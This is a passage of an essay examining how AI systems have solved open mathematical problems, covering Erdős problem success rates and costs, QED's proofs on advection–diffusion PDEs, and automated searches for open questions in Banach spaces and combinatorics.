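| Study | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 problems | 5 apparently new | 0.7% |
| Feng and colleagues, with older solutions included | 700 problems | 13 | 1.9% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, benchmark run | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |

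The rates measure different things, despite being similar. In the Gemini project the agent could answer in ordinary language, and the 1.9% includes credit for finding a published solution. The 353 formal statements included variants and separate parts of the same problem, and were listed because somebody had translated them into Lean. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures because they seemed difficult and interesting, so solving 2.9% of them is a much stronger result than solving 2.5% of the formal statements.

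The studies also used different models at different times, and the list was changing. Easy problems leave the list once somebody solves them, so a later system with the same ability would tend to have a lower success rate. The numbers are also small, so even if the 68 conjectures were a random sample of hard problems, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

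Requiring a Lean proof lowers the rate by an unknown amount, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

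Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, but this covers only the problems that the agent solved. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the cost of searching all 353 statements to find the tractable ones. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The true figure could well be higher, because failed searches continued until they reached the limit.

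For the benchmark run, 68 attempts at $300 come to $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two solutions. This figure is slightly artificial because OpenAI had not yet published its prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the team used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Most of the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. In the same run, the model also disproved problem 1 for $405, but the team did not count this solution because it exceeded the $300 limit. The total spending divided by all three solutions is about $12,000 each.

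The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. The average rose because most of the additional attempts were on problems the model never solved, and others solved problems 74 and 126 again. Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 modest for an important open problem, and it is certainly less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take. These figures exclude the time people spent checking the statements, searching the literature and trying to understand the proofs. Feng and colleagues found the literature search the longest and most arduous part of their project.

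These rates may not hold in analysis either. Language models have been more successful in number theory and combinatorics than in most other fields, and Lean's library is well developed there. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland calls the Erdős problems "a category of their own", consisting mostly of individual questions. A problem in PDEs often depends on a long chain of estimates and on theory that nobody has formalised.

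### Evidence that a problem was hard

Problem 1 is a good example of well-documented difficulty. The problem is to find the smallest N for which there are n different whole numbers, none larger than N, with no two subsets having the same sum. The powers of two always work, and for n = 4 they give {1, 2, 4, 8}, with N = 8. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, with a smaller N of 7.

The 2ⁿ subsets have distinct sums, all whole numbers between 0 and nN, so 2ⁿ ≤ nN + 1 and N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser improved this bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. In the other direction, Bohman constructed sets with N at about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N/2ⁿ can be made as small as one likes by taking n large enough.

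Erdős dated problem 1 to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". People had published upper and lower bounds and still could not close the gap, which suggests that the problem is hard and not just neglected. Its age alone would show little, since problem 707 was also listed as open although Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question.

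Prize money is a rougher guide. Erdős offered more for problems he considered important or difficult, but Bloom left some problems with large prizes out of the 68 and included many with no prize.

Reports of failure are harder to find, since mathematicians seldom publish papers about ideas that did not work. The unit distance problem is an exception. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians describe what they knew of the problem before the AI solution. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct a counterexample and made no progress. He had thought of an approach close to the successful one but found it intimidating because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail.

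Even so, people may have neglected the right approach to a famous problem. Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős consistently said it was true. To find the counterexample, a mathematician had to spend serious time trying to disprove the conjecture, believe that Erdős's original construction could be extended to other number systems, and know the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine contributors would have found a counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. But nobody had a particular reason to bring such a group together.

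Attempts to prove a false conjecture are bound to fail, so their failure is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample. This also applies to problems 1 and 74. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that the networks in problem 74 could need infinitely many colours, but GPT-6 Astra proved that three are enough if the networks are close enough to two-colourable. When an AI system refutes a conjecture, it is worth finding out how many people had seriously tried to refute it.

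Neglect is often easier to recognise than difficulty. The only paper on a problem may be the one that posed it, or the solution may follow quickly from a known theorem. Barreto, who helped to solve problem 728, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor.

### The objection from hindsight

Any solved problem can look easy afterwards. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could have easily solved their problems, but they made that judgment after reading the answers. Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious. If critics reclassify every problem as neglected once an AI system has solved it, no solution could show that AI systems can solve hard problems.

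Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge and the Collège de France replies to this objection in his contribution to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so a rough measure of difficulty is

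2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs after receiving the hint. Ten yes-or-no choices, for example, correspond to 1,024 possible lines of attack. A surprising hint should count for more than its length suggests, because an expert would be unlikely to try it early.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This gives only one bit of information, but a valuable one, since Gowers had thought about the problem without ever considering that the conjecture might be false. The second hint would be to generalise Erdős's construction. Will Sawin, another of the nine, suggested a further hint about which sequence of number systems to try. Gowers concludes that the full series of hints would be fairly short. He suspects that an expert would need a much longer series to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a bound for the related distinct distances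 problem, which introduced several unexpected ideas.

So Gowers partly accepts that this solution was easier than the problem's fame suggested, but he gives a reason that others can examine and dispute. He also expects AI systems to solve many problems soon that will be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

The measure is still informal, and Gowers admits to "speculating wildly". The people who proposed the hints had seen the solution, so hindsight may have influenced their choice. A better test would be to give the hints to experts who had not seen the proof and record how far they got.

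A simpler safeguard is to write down which problems are hard before anyone solves them. On April 16, 2026, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from the early AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial. The list included the unit distance problem, which was solved about a month later. The 68 conjectures serve the same purpose on a larger scale. Experts can still misjudge difficulty. Problem 74 was also on Bloom's list, yet GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt, once for $47, with an elementary argument.

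Some problems had a reputation for difficulty long before any AI system attempted them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months to December 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. Neglect can no longer explain AI systems' results as a whole, though it may still explain a particular one. In analysis, many open questions appear in a single paper and on no list, so the mathematician who posed a question is often the best person to judge whether it was hard or neglected, because they know what they tried.

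## Advection and diffusion: an expert's unsolved PDE questions given to a machine

In the spring of 2026, Xiaoqian Xu of Duke Kunshan University, who studies how fluids mix, gave an AI system several unsolved questions from his own research. He could say what answers he had expected and where he had thought new methods were necessary, information that most problem lists don't include. The questions concern the advection–diffusion equation, which describes how a dye moves when a fluid carries it along and it also spreads by itself.

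### Stirring a dye

Take a square of fluid that wraps around, so that whatever leaves on one side enters on the opposite side. Let ρ(x, y, t) be the concentration of dye, measured from its average, so that ρ averages zero. If the fluid has velocity u and the dye has diffusivity μ, then

∂ρ/∂t + u·∇ρ = μΔρ.

The gradient ∇ρ consists of the rates of change of ρ in the x and y directions, and Δρ is the sum of its second derivatives in x and y. Without the advection term u·∇ρ, the equation is the two-dimensional heat equation.

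Write ‖ρ‖ for the square root of ∫ρ² dx dy, which measures how uneven the dye is. Multiply the equation by ρ and integrate over the square. If the fluid is incompressible, the advection term integrates to zero, because such a flow only moves the dye around. The diffusion term behaves as it did for the metal ring, and the result is the energy identity:

d/dt ‖ρ‖² = −2μ‖∇ρ‖².

The velocity does not appear in this identity, so stirring evens out the dye only indirectly, by stretching it into thin filaments with steep edges. This raises ‖∇ρ‖ and speeds up diffusion.

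Let R = ‖∇ρ‖/‖ρ‖. For the ripple sin(nx), R equals n, so R is large when the pattern is fine. The energy identity becomes

d/dt ‖ρ‖ = −μR²‖ρ‖,

and if R never exceeds some number L, then

‖ρ(t)‖ ≥ ‖ρ(0)‖e^(−μL²t).

With μ = 0.01 and L = 10, for example, the unevenness can shrink by at most a factor of e in each unit of time. A lower bound like this limits how fast any flow of a given type can mix. An upper bound can show that one such flow mixes well, but a lower bound is needed to show that no other would do much better.

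### The Batchelor scale and Doering's conjecture

The speed limit holds only if R stays bounded. Stirring keeps thinning the filaments, while diffusion erases the thinnest ones first. *Bounds on the rate of enhanced dissipation* (2020) describes the Batchelor scale as the length at which these two effects balance. For a flow whose velocity changes by about one unit per unit of distance, this length is roughly √μ. If R levels off near 1/√μ, the decay rate μR² levels off near 1, however small the diffusivity is.

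Christopher Miles and Charles Doering saw this levelling-off in simulations. *Enhanced Dissipation via time-modulated velocity fields* (2025) states Doering's conjecture that the filamentation length settles down to a constant, the Batchelor scale. The filamentation length is a ratio whose denominator is ‖ρ‖ and whose numerator is the same norm computed after dividing each ripple's strength by its frequency. A single ripple of frequency n therefore has filamentation length 1/n.

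The idea is false in full generality. Rowan (2025), in *Superexponential dissipation enhancement on 𝕋ᵈ*, constructed a bounded flow and a starting pattern for which ‖ρ‖ decays double-exponentially, which is essentially the fastest decay the known general lower bound allows. The flow moves the dye from one pure ripple to a finer one and leaves almost nothing coarse behind. The construction is very delicate because any coarse remainder would decay more slowly than the fine ripples and soon dominate.

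The useful question is therefore which flows prevent dye from decaying faster than exponentially. For one type of random stirring, *Lower bounds on the top Lyapunov exponent for linear PDEs* (2024) places the Batchelor scale between μ² and √μ, up to logarithmic factors. In *Sequential Exponential Lower Bounds for the Advection-Diffusion Equation with Shear Flows*, Huang and Xu (2025) studied flows along parallel lines, where the speed U(t, y) depends only on time and the line. They proved by contradiction that dye in these flows cannot decay faster than every exponential.

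Their argument gives an exponential lower bound, but only at a sequence of times, and it gives no formula for the rate. They also showed that a shear flow can cause faster-than-exponential decay if stirring and diffusion alternate, so the limit on the decay rate depends on the two acting simultaneously. Xu's questions for the AI system grew out of this work.

### How QED accepts or rejects a proof

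Xu gave the questions to QED, the open-source system in which separate agents plan, write and check a proof. QED has no mathematical model of its own, and for this project it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through a coding agent, with the same instructions it uses in every other field.

The prover has to write in a format that makes checking easier. It must state each cited theorem exactly and give its source. It must also tag every difficult original step and write it out in full. An and colleagues added this last rule to keep models from skipping details in the hard parts.

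The verifier opens each cited source, looks for the theorem and compares the wording. It also checks that the intermediate claims together prove the full result. It then goes through the proof step by step, marking each assertion as a pass, a fail or uncertain, and looks for hard steps that the prover left untagged. A separate agent, which never sees the proof, reads the reports and decides whether to stop or try again. In the version that An and colleagues had released by April 2026, a proof had to pass every verifier, and QED stopped after nine unsuccessful rounds by default.

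There is some evidence that this procedure helps. The team gave GPT-5.5 Pro two probability problems directly, with five attempts at each, and none of the ten answers was a complete proof. QED proved both, but only in the mode that plans the proof first. The team chose those two problems because QED had already solved them, so the comparison favours QED.

Xu wrote the problem statements and gave no hints during the runs. He asked for the strongest possible estimates and weak assumptions on the flow. Afterwards he read the accepted proofs, edited their wording and assembled the paper. None of the proofs is in Lean, so confidence in them depends on QED's verifier and on Xu's reading.

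A well-chosen problem statement can also contain part of the solution. In one question, Xu asked about flows that repeat very rapidly because he expected such a flow to behave like its average over time, and QED's proof compares the flow with that average.

### What QED proved

An and Xu published the results in May 2026. They cover three settings:

- For a shear flow without diffusion, the filamentation length never falls below a constant divided by 1 + t², provided that the total variation of the speed from line to line stays bounded.
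- For a shear flow of bounded speed with a small diffusivity, ‖ρ(t)‖ ≥ ‖ρ(0)‖e^(−ct) at all times, with a formula for c. The filamentation length also stays above a positive constant.
- For any incompressible flow that repeats periodically and has a bounded velocity gradient, an exponential lower bound holds once the repetition is fast enough.

The result without diffusion surprised Xu. He had asked QED to prove or disprove it, and according to *QED Solves Two Open Problems in Analysis*, a post on Chenyang An's website, he had thought a counterexample might be possible. This was reasonable, since Huang and Xu constructed a rougher shear flow whose filaments thin exponentially fast. QED proved in its first round that filaments cannot thin this fast when the total variation is bounded.

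Rowan had already remarked, without giving a proof, that spectral theory rules out faster-than-exponential decay for steady and periodic flows. If the remark is right, the result on periodic flows mainly adds formulas for the decay rate and for how fast the flow must repeat. An and Xu call these formulas explicit, but the formulas contain a constant that the proof shows to be finite by contradiction, without calculating it, so a reader could not work out the threshold for a particular flow from the formula alone.

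### Why fine ripples cannot take over

The proof that the filamentation length stays positive starts by splitting the dye into waves in the x direction. A shear flow never turns a wave of one x-frequency into a wave of another, so each frequency k can be studied separately. The next step is to split the wave of frequency k into ripples in the y direction and choose a cutoff N. C is the energy (the contribution to ‖ρ‖²) of the coarse ripples, whose y-frequency is at most N, and F is the energy of the finer ones.

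Diffusion removes energy from a ripple with frequencies k and l at a rate of 2μ(k² + l²) times its energy. Every fine ripple has l at least N + 1, and (N + 1)² − N² = 2N + 1. So the rate per unit of energy is at least 2μ(2N + 1) higher for the fine ripples than for the coarse ones.

If the shear's speed never exceeds M, it can move energy from coarse ripples to fine ones at a rate of at most 2|k|M√(CF).

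Suppose that C starts at least as large as F, and that F later reaches C. At that moment √(CF) = F. The shear can then increase F − C at a rate of at most 4|k|MF, because any energy it adds to the fine ripples comes from the coarse ones. Diffusion decreases F − C at a rate of at least 2μ(2N + 1)F. If N is at least |k|M/μ, diffusion is stronger, so F can never exceed C, and the coarse ripples always hold at least half of the remaining energy.

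For μ = 0.01, M = 1 and k = 1, the condition gives N = 100, and the rates are 4.02F for diffusion and 4F for the shear. With N = 99, the diffusion rate would be only 3.98F and the argument would fail.

Since half of the energy has a y-frequency of at most N, the filamentation length is at least 1/√(2(k² + N²)), or about 0.007 in this example. The Batchelor scale is √0.01 = 0.1, about 14 times longer. The theorem therefore proves that the filaments stop getting thinner, but not that they stop at the Batchelor scale, as Doering expected. The gap is wider for a dye with many x-frequencies, for which An and Xu guarantee only a length proportional to μ², the same power of μ as in the result on random stirring.

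The same argument also nearly proves the exponential lower bound. Since F never exceeds C, the coarse energy shrinks at a rate of at most 2μ(k² + N²) + 2|k|M, so ‖ρ‖ cannot decay faster than an exponential with half that rate, which is about 101 in the example.

The paper instead contains a separate, much longer proof of this bound, which extends the solution to negative times and analyses it by frequency in time. It gives a better constant in front of the exponential, but the rate depends on μ in the same way. It also uses a constant of 10,000 where 19 would do. An and Xu admit that the proof is "a bit tedious" and explain that they asked for the best possible estimate and for weak assumptions. QED's verifier tests whether a proof is correct, but a reader still has to find the short version.

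### The record of the verifier

QED produced 66 candidate proofs for this project. Its verifier accepted 14, and Xu confirmed that all 14 were correct. The AI work cost about $600 and took less than 36 hours.

The count of fourteen accepted proofs overstates the number of discoveries. The paper contains four theorems proved by QED, and the team's repository holds simpler versions of some of them, which probably account for part of the difference. The cost comes to about $150 per theorem in the paper, excluding Xu's time.

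An and colleagues report 17 accepted proofs across all projects, none of which an expert later rejected. Most of them probably come from this project. If so, the record depends largely on one reader and on a group of closely related estimates. Nobody has reported how many of the proofs the verifier rejected were correct, so its record may be partly the result of very strict checking.

A correct proof can also fail to do what the expert wanted. Xu asked QED to show that the decay rate in the second result, which can be as large as a constant divided by μ, has the best possible dependence on μ. QED gave an example in which the fluid does not move and the dye starts as ripples of frequency about 1/μ. These ripples decay at a rate of about 1/μ, but only because they are so fine from the start. The calculation is correct, but it leaves open whether the rate can be that large for a fixed dye in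 a fixed flow. An and Xu kept the argument in the paper and noted that the AI had not fully understood the request.

### The questions QED did not answer

Xu's first batch contained four problems. QED proved the result on shear flows without diffusion in round 1 and answered another question in round 3. It gave up on the remaining two after nine rounds each.

The question that took three rounds is good evidence of how difficult the problems were. Xu and Yupei Huang wanted to know whether a Batchelor scale exists for shear flows, and both thought they might need new tools. QED showed that their own exponential lower bound was already equivalent to the existence of such a scale. Two experts had thought about the problem and misjudged it, so it was not simply neglected. But it was only months old, and the proofs of both solved problems were three to five pages long.

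*QED Solves Two Open Problems in Analysis* does not describe the two failures or give their subject. In the later evaluation, Xu's questions made up three of the 18 projects, and QED solved one of those three. An and colleagues disclose five of the unsolved problems, four in probability and one in operator algebras. They withheld details of some others because mathematicians are still working on them. That is a fair reason, but outsiders cannot see which PDE questions QED failed to solve, or whether they were much harder than the ones it solved.

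### Significance rated by comparable journal

The experts who supplied the projects also rated the significance of the solutions. In three of the five ratings, they named journals that publish work of a similar standard.

| Field | Projects | Solved | Cost of each solution | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10 | 2 | $1,000 and $200 | *Electronic Journal of Probability* or *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* for one; PhD-level for the other |
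| Operator algebras | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Algebraic geometry | 2 | 1 | $100 | "Moderately difficult" |
| Fluid PDEs | 3 | 1 | $600 | *Journal of Differential Equations* or *SIAM Journal on Mathematical Analysis* |
| Inverse problems | 1 | 1 | $50 | *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications* |

The journals named in the ratings are all established, and an ordinary paper in one of them is a solid contribution that interests mainly specialists. The ratings are therefore fairly modest, and the PDE results are consistent with them. The results turn a bound without explicit constants into one with formulas for them, extend it to all times, and settle a question about which shear flows can mix exponentially.

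The ratings are still weak evidence of exactly where the work ranks. They are not decisions by journals, whose referees would also ask whether the results were new and clearly presented. The raters chose the questions themselves, presumably because they cared about the answers, and some had a stake in the outcome. Xu is an author of the paper on his own project. The experts An and colleagues listed in April for the inverse problem included Qihao Ye, who helped build QED. Each of the five results also received only one assessment, so there is no way to tell whether another specialist would have named the same journals.

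A rating of this kind covers the question as well as the proof. Xu decided which flows and measures of mixing were worth studying, and a referee would give credit for that. In the inverse problem, the experts first stated conditions that were too weak and noticed only when they read QED's solution. They corrected the statement and ran the system again.

The algebraic geometry result can be compared more directly with human work. A specialist had thought the theorem worth proving and had already proved it, but had not released the proof when QED received the question. The expert found QED's proof correct, different from the human one, and "elementary and elegant".

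## Banach spaces: open questions collected from the literature by machine

Xu wrote the questions for QED himself, but most open questions in analysis are scattered through research papers. In 2026 several teams built systems that search papers for such questions and try to answer them. Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva built one for Banach space theory. Antonio is a doctoral student in mathematics at Lancaster University, and Pablo works in computer science at the University of Bern.

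### Banach spaces and operators

A Banach space is a collection of vectors that one can add and multiply by numbers. Each vector has a length, called its norm. The space has no gaps, meaning that any sequence whose terms eventually all lie as close together as one likes has a limit in the space. In analysis the vectors are usually functions or infinite lists of numbers. In c₀, for example, they are lists whose entries tend to zero, and the norm is the size of the largest entry. In ℓ₂ the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

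An operator is a map from one Banach space to another that preserves addition and multiplication by numbers and never lengthens a vector by more than a fixed factor. One example, from the heat equation, is the map that takes the initial temperature around a ring to the temperature one minute later.

### Problems chosen by people

The project began as an automatic search. When many of the model's answers passed checking, Acuaviva and Acuaviva also gave it five harder problems that people had chosen. Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland, both specialists in the field, proposed two each, and Antonio Acuaviva proposed one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced proofs for all five.

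Four of the proofs were essentially correct. Acuaviva and Acuaviva mostly had to rewrite them, fix small errors and citations, and fill in steps described as "immediate". The proof for Antonio Acuaviva's problem, about 50 pages in its final form, needed much more work. The model's version had the right structure and most of the details, but it only sketched some parts of the argument and used some terms before defining them.

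These are good results on serious problems, but they do not give a success rate, because Acuaviva and Acuaviva do not report how many other human-chosen problems the model failed to solve.

### Problems found by the pipeline

The automatic search worked as follows:

1. Scripts collected the source files of functional analysis papers from arXiv, a public server where mathematicians post their papers.
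2. The scripts searched the text for phrases such as "Conjecture", "we ask" and "we do not know". They kept papers that contained at least one such phrase and seemed relevant, which left 1,433.
3. They ranked these papers and divided them into twenty groups, so that agents working in parallel would not duplicate each other's work.
4. An agent read the passage and checked a shared record of earlier attempts. It also looked for an existing answer, since many papers pose a question and answer it a page later.
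5. If the question still seemed open, the agent tried to prove or disprove it, without any hints about that particular problem.
6. It filed the outcome under a category such as "full solution", "counterexample" or "partial result". Acuaviva and Acuaviva then chose some of the results and checked them.

| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers searched for questions | 1,433 |
| Records of attempts | 925 |
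| Claimed full solutions, not yet reviewed | 126 |
| Claimed counterexamples, not yet reviewed | 102 |
| Partial or conditional results, not yet reviewed | 225 |
| Questions that the agents found already answered in the literature | 256 |
| Results that passed human review | 31 |
| Results that failed human review | 10 |

Acuaviva and Acuaviva counted papers rather than questions, so the number of questions found is unknown. The 925 records can't be used as the denominator of a success rate either, because they include notes on searches and abandoned attempts.

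About three-quarters of the reviewed results passed. At that rate, about 170 of the 228 unreviewed solutions and counterexamples would be correct. But Acuaviva and Acuaviva chose which results to examine, and the 31 that passed may include partial results. A correct answer may also already be known, because the agents did not search the literature exhaustively.

The agents classified 256 questions as already answered, more than they claimed to settle themselves. For 140 of these, they found a paper that answered the question explicitly. The answers to the other 116 followed from known theorems once the agents had restated the questions. If the agents are right, the word "open" in an old paper is as unreliable in this field as it was on Bloom's list of Erdős problems.

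Extraction can also introduce errors, because a question in a paper often depends on definitions given many pages earlier. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of research questions, built to train language models. The team's agents extracted 20,835 questions from 1,233 papers, web pages and problem lists, and 14,056 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Nearly 23% of these concern analysis, PDEs or dynamics. In a sample of 500, a model judged that only 67% of the questions made sense on their own when first extracted. This rose to 94% after a second agent reread the source and added the missing definitions.

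### What kinds of question the pipeline settled

Acuaviva and Acuaviva print five sample results, which they chose arbitrarily. Three are counterexamples or constructions that settle a question completely. The other two answer a question about maps without fixed points, but only for a large class of spaces, so the general case remains open.

One counterexample answers a question that Bruno de Mendonça Braga published in 2017: if a map from a space X into a pair of spaces preserves large distances up to a constant factor, must one of its two components do the same on some infinite-dimensional part of X?

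The pipeline's answer is no. Its map sends each vector x of ℓ₂ to the pair

(x cos θ, x sin θ),

where the angle θ depends only on the length of x and swings slowly between 0 and 90 degrees as the length grows. The pair as a whole preserves distances up to a constant factor. But at lengths of about 6.4 and 402, and at infinitely many greater lengths, θ is 90 degrees and the first half of the pair is zero. The vectors x and −x are then far apart, yet the first half sends both to the same point. The second half fails in the same way at other lengths, such as 54 and 2,980. Every line through the origin contains vectors of all these lengths, so neither half works on any part of the space.

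The proof fits on about a page and uses only trigonometry and basic estimates. A specialist who had thought of making the angle depend on length could probably have finished the proof in a day. Questions like this suit automatic search because one clever example settles them and a reader can check it quickly.

### The toroidal Elton–Odell theorem

In the ordinary plane, at most five vectors of length 1 can all be more than 1 apart, because neighbouring vectors among six equally spaced ones are exactly 1 apart. In the infinite-dimensional space ℓ₂, the vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on are all √2 apart. Kottman proved in 1975 that every infinite-dimensional Banach space contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 that are more than 1 apart. His theorem allows the distances to get arbitrarily close to 1. Elton and Odell proved in 1981 that one can always choose the vectors at least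 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

*Symmetrically separated sequences in the unit sphere of a Banach space* (Hájek, Kania and Russo, 2017) studies a stricter condition, in which the sums x + y must be long as well as the differences x − y, and proves the counterpart of Kottman's theorem. *A note on symmetric separation in Banach spaces* (Russo, 2019) gives a short proof of the counterpart of the Elton–Odell theorem.

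The proof starts with vectors u₁, u₂, u₃, … whose differences are all longer than 1 by a fixed margin. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite subsequence in which the sums of pairs are either all long or all short. If they are long, the proof is done. If they are short, Russo replaces the vectors with u₁ + u₂, u₁ + u₃, u₁ + u₄, …, scaled down slightly so that none is longer than 1. Subtracting one new vector from another cancels u₁ and leaves an old difference, which is long. Adding two of them gives 2u₁ plus later terms, and Russo chooses the sequence so that the later terms cannot cancel much of 2u₁.

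In a complex Banach space, multiplying a vector by any complex number θ of absolute value 1, not just 1 or −1, leaves its length unchanged. Hájek and colleagues asked whether the Elton–Odell theorem remains true when ‖x − θy‖ must be at least 1 + ε for every such θ, a condition they called toroidal separation.

By 2026 specialists had proved it for spaces with certain additional geometric properties. For all other spaces they knew only that the distances could exceed 1, possibly by amounts that shrink to zero. Russo's method does not carry over directly, because for a rotation of 30 degrees the remaining multiple of u₁ has a length of only about 0.52, and the argument no longer guarantees a distance above 1.

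The model's proof starts from the assumption that the theorem fails in some space. Then, far along a suitable sequence, there is a finite collection of vectors such that every later vector of a certain simple type can be rotated to lie within a distance barely more than 1 of some member. Subtracting the rotated vector from that member gives a new vector whose length is close to 1. Repeating this step with earlier and earlier collections produces a sum of separate pieces, each of length about 1, and the length of the sum stays bounded however many pieces there are.

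Such sums exist in c₀, where a list of N ones followed by zeros has length 1 for every N. But c₀ contains an explicit sequence with toroidal separation √2, and a standard theorem transfers a slightly smaller separation to every space that contains a copy of c₀. The same approach works for ℓ₁, whose norm adds up the sizes of the entries. Rosenthal's theorems from 1974 and 1994 show that every remaining space has one of two structures, and the bounded sum leads to a contradiction in both.

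The main step turns a failure of separation into a bounded sum. Most of the other tools were available when Hájek and colleagues posed the question, which suggests that specialists could have solved it. Kania had written a paper on toroidal separation that year, though, so the question was not simply neglected. The model also found a second proof by a different method, but Acuaviva and Acuaviva had not fully checked it when they published.

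### The question on strictly cosingular operators

An operator is strictly singular if, on every infinite-dimensional subspace, it shrinks some vectors by as large a factor as one likes. An operator T from X to Y is strictly cosingular if its outputs never fill an infinite-dimensional quotient of Y. (A quotient is the space that remains when one ignores some of the directions in Y.)

The adjoint T* relates the two ideas. It takes a measurement f, which assigns a number to each vector in Y, to the measurement T*f, which assigns f(Tx) to each vector x in X. The measurements on Y form a Banach space called the dual of Y.

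If an operator T from a Banach space X to a Banach space Y has a strictly singular adjoint T*, then T is strictly cosingular. Pełczyński showed in the 1960s that the converse can fail. His example is the inclusion of c₀ in the space of all bounded sequences, which is not separable, meaning that no countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every other point. This left open whether the converse holds whenever Y is separable.

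In *Descriptive set theoretic methods applied to strictly singular and strictly cosingular operators* (2008), Androulakis and Beanland sorted the strictly singular operators defined on the dual of a separable space into an increasing series of classes. J. Diestel had asked whether something similar was possible for strictly cosingular operators. If the converse held for separable Y, each strictly cosingular operator T could go into the class of its adjoint. Androulakis and Beanland did not know whether it held, and in 2012 Beanland posted the question on MathOverflow.

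The question was difficult because the two definitions involve different kinds of subspace. If T* is not strictly singular, then on some infinite-dimensional space of measurements it shrinks nothing by more than a fixed factor. Concluding that T is not strictly cosingular requires such a space that is also weak-star closed, meaning roughly that it contains the limits of measurements that converge at every vector. The first space may not be weak-star closed.

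The model's proof builds a new space that does. Since Y is separable, a sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, … comes arbitrarily close to every point of Y. The proof goes through this sequence and alternates between two choices:

- For each yₙ, it picks a vector xₙ in X on which the measurements chosen so far take the right values.
- It then picks one more measurement that is consistent with all the pairs already made.

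Each pair imposes one linear condition on the next measurement. The measurements form an infinite-dimensional space, so finitely many conditions always leave another measurement to choose. The pairs then define an operator that partly reverses T. This shows that T, composed with a quotient map, sends its domain onto an infinite-dimensional quotient of Y, so T is not strictly cosingular.

The argument takes about nine pages, including proofs of several standard facts. *On the duality problem for weakly compact, strictly singular operators* (2005) had already settled another old question of Pełczyński's with a two-page counterexample.

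### What eighteen years cost

When Y is separable, the adjoint T* is defined on the dual of a separable space, so the 2008 classification already covers it. Together with the new theorem, the 2008 result appears to give the classification that Diestel asked about. Most of the argument had therefore been in print for eighteen years, and one missing step delayed the conclusion.

The field as a whole probably lost little. Androulakis and Beanland published their paper without the answer, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva mention no other project that depended on it. But such losses are easy to underestimate, because mathematicians rarely record the papers they decided not to write.

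In another problem, posted on MathOverflow in 2016, Beanland asked whether a large class of operators into L₁, a standard space of functions, could always pass through an especially well-behaved intermediate space. Bill Johnson replied with a proof that they could. Specialists then used Johnson's observation to show that a single intermediate space works for all of these operators whose starting space is separable. The general version of the question, for ranges other than L₁, remained open until the model solved it for the 2026 study.

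### Bolzano and the authors of the source papers

In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Their agents extracted about 3,800 open problems from four sets of papers, including those accepted to STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference. The agents discarded problems they found were already solved and added the definitions needed to understand the rest.

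Bolzano gave each problem a fixed number of rounds. In each round, several copies of a model worked on the problem in parallel, and a verifier selected which ideas to keep in shared notes. None of the models could search the web or run code. Models then checked promising answers against the original question, and the team sent results to the researchers who wrote the source papers.

| Source of the problems | Attempted | Rounds | Promising | Solved | Success rate |
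|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers on combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 4 | 250 | About 90 | 5.6% |
| STOC 2026 | 420 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Earlier computer science conferences | 900 | 2 | 57 | About 40 | 4.4% |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 2 | 137 | About 80 | 9.1% |

Zámečník and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance and counted every attempt, so readers can calculate a success rate, which they cannot do for the Banach space study. But most of the counts of solved problems are estimates based partly on language models' judgements. The low rate for STOC 2026 reflects a stricter standard, since the team counted only the four results that it had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. For two of these, the authors reviewed only the main idea.

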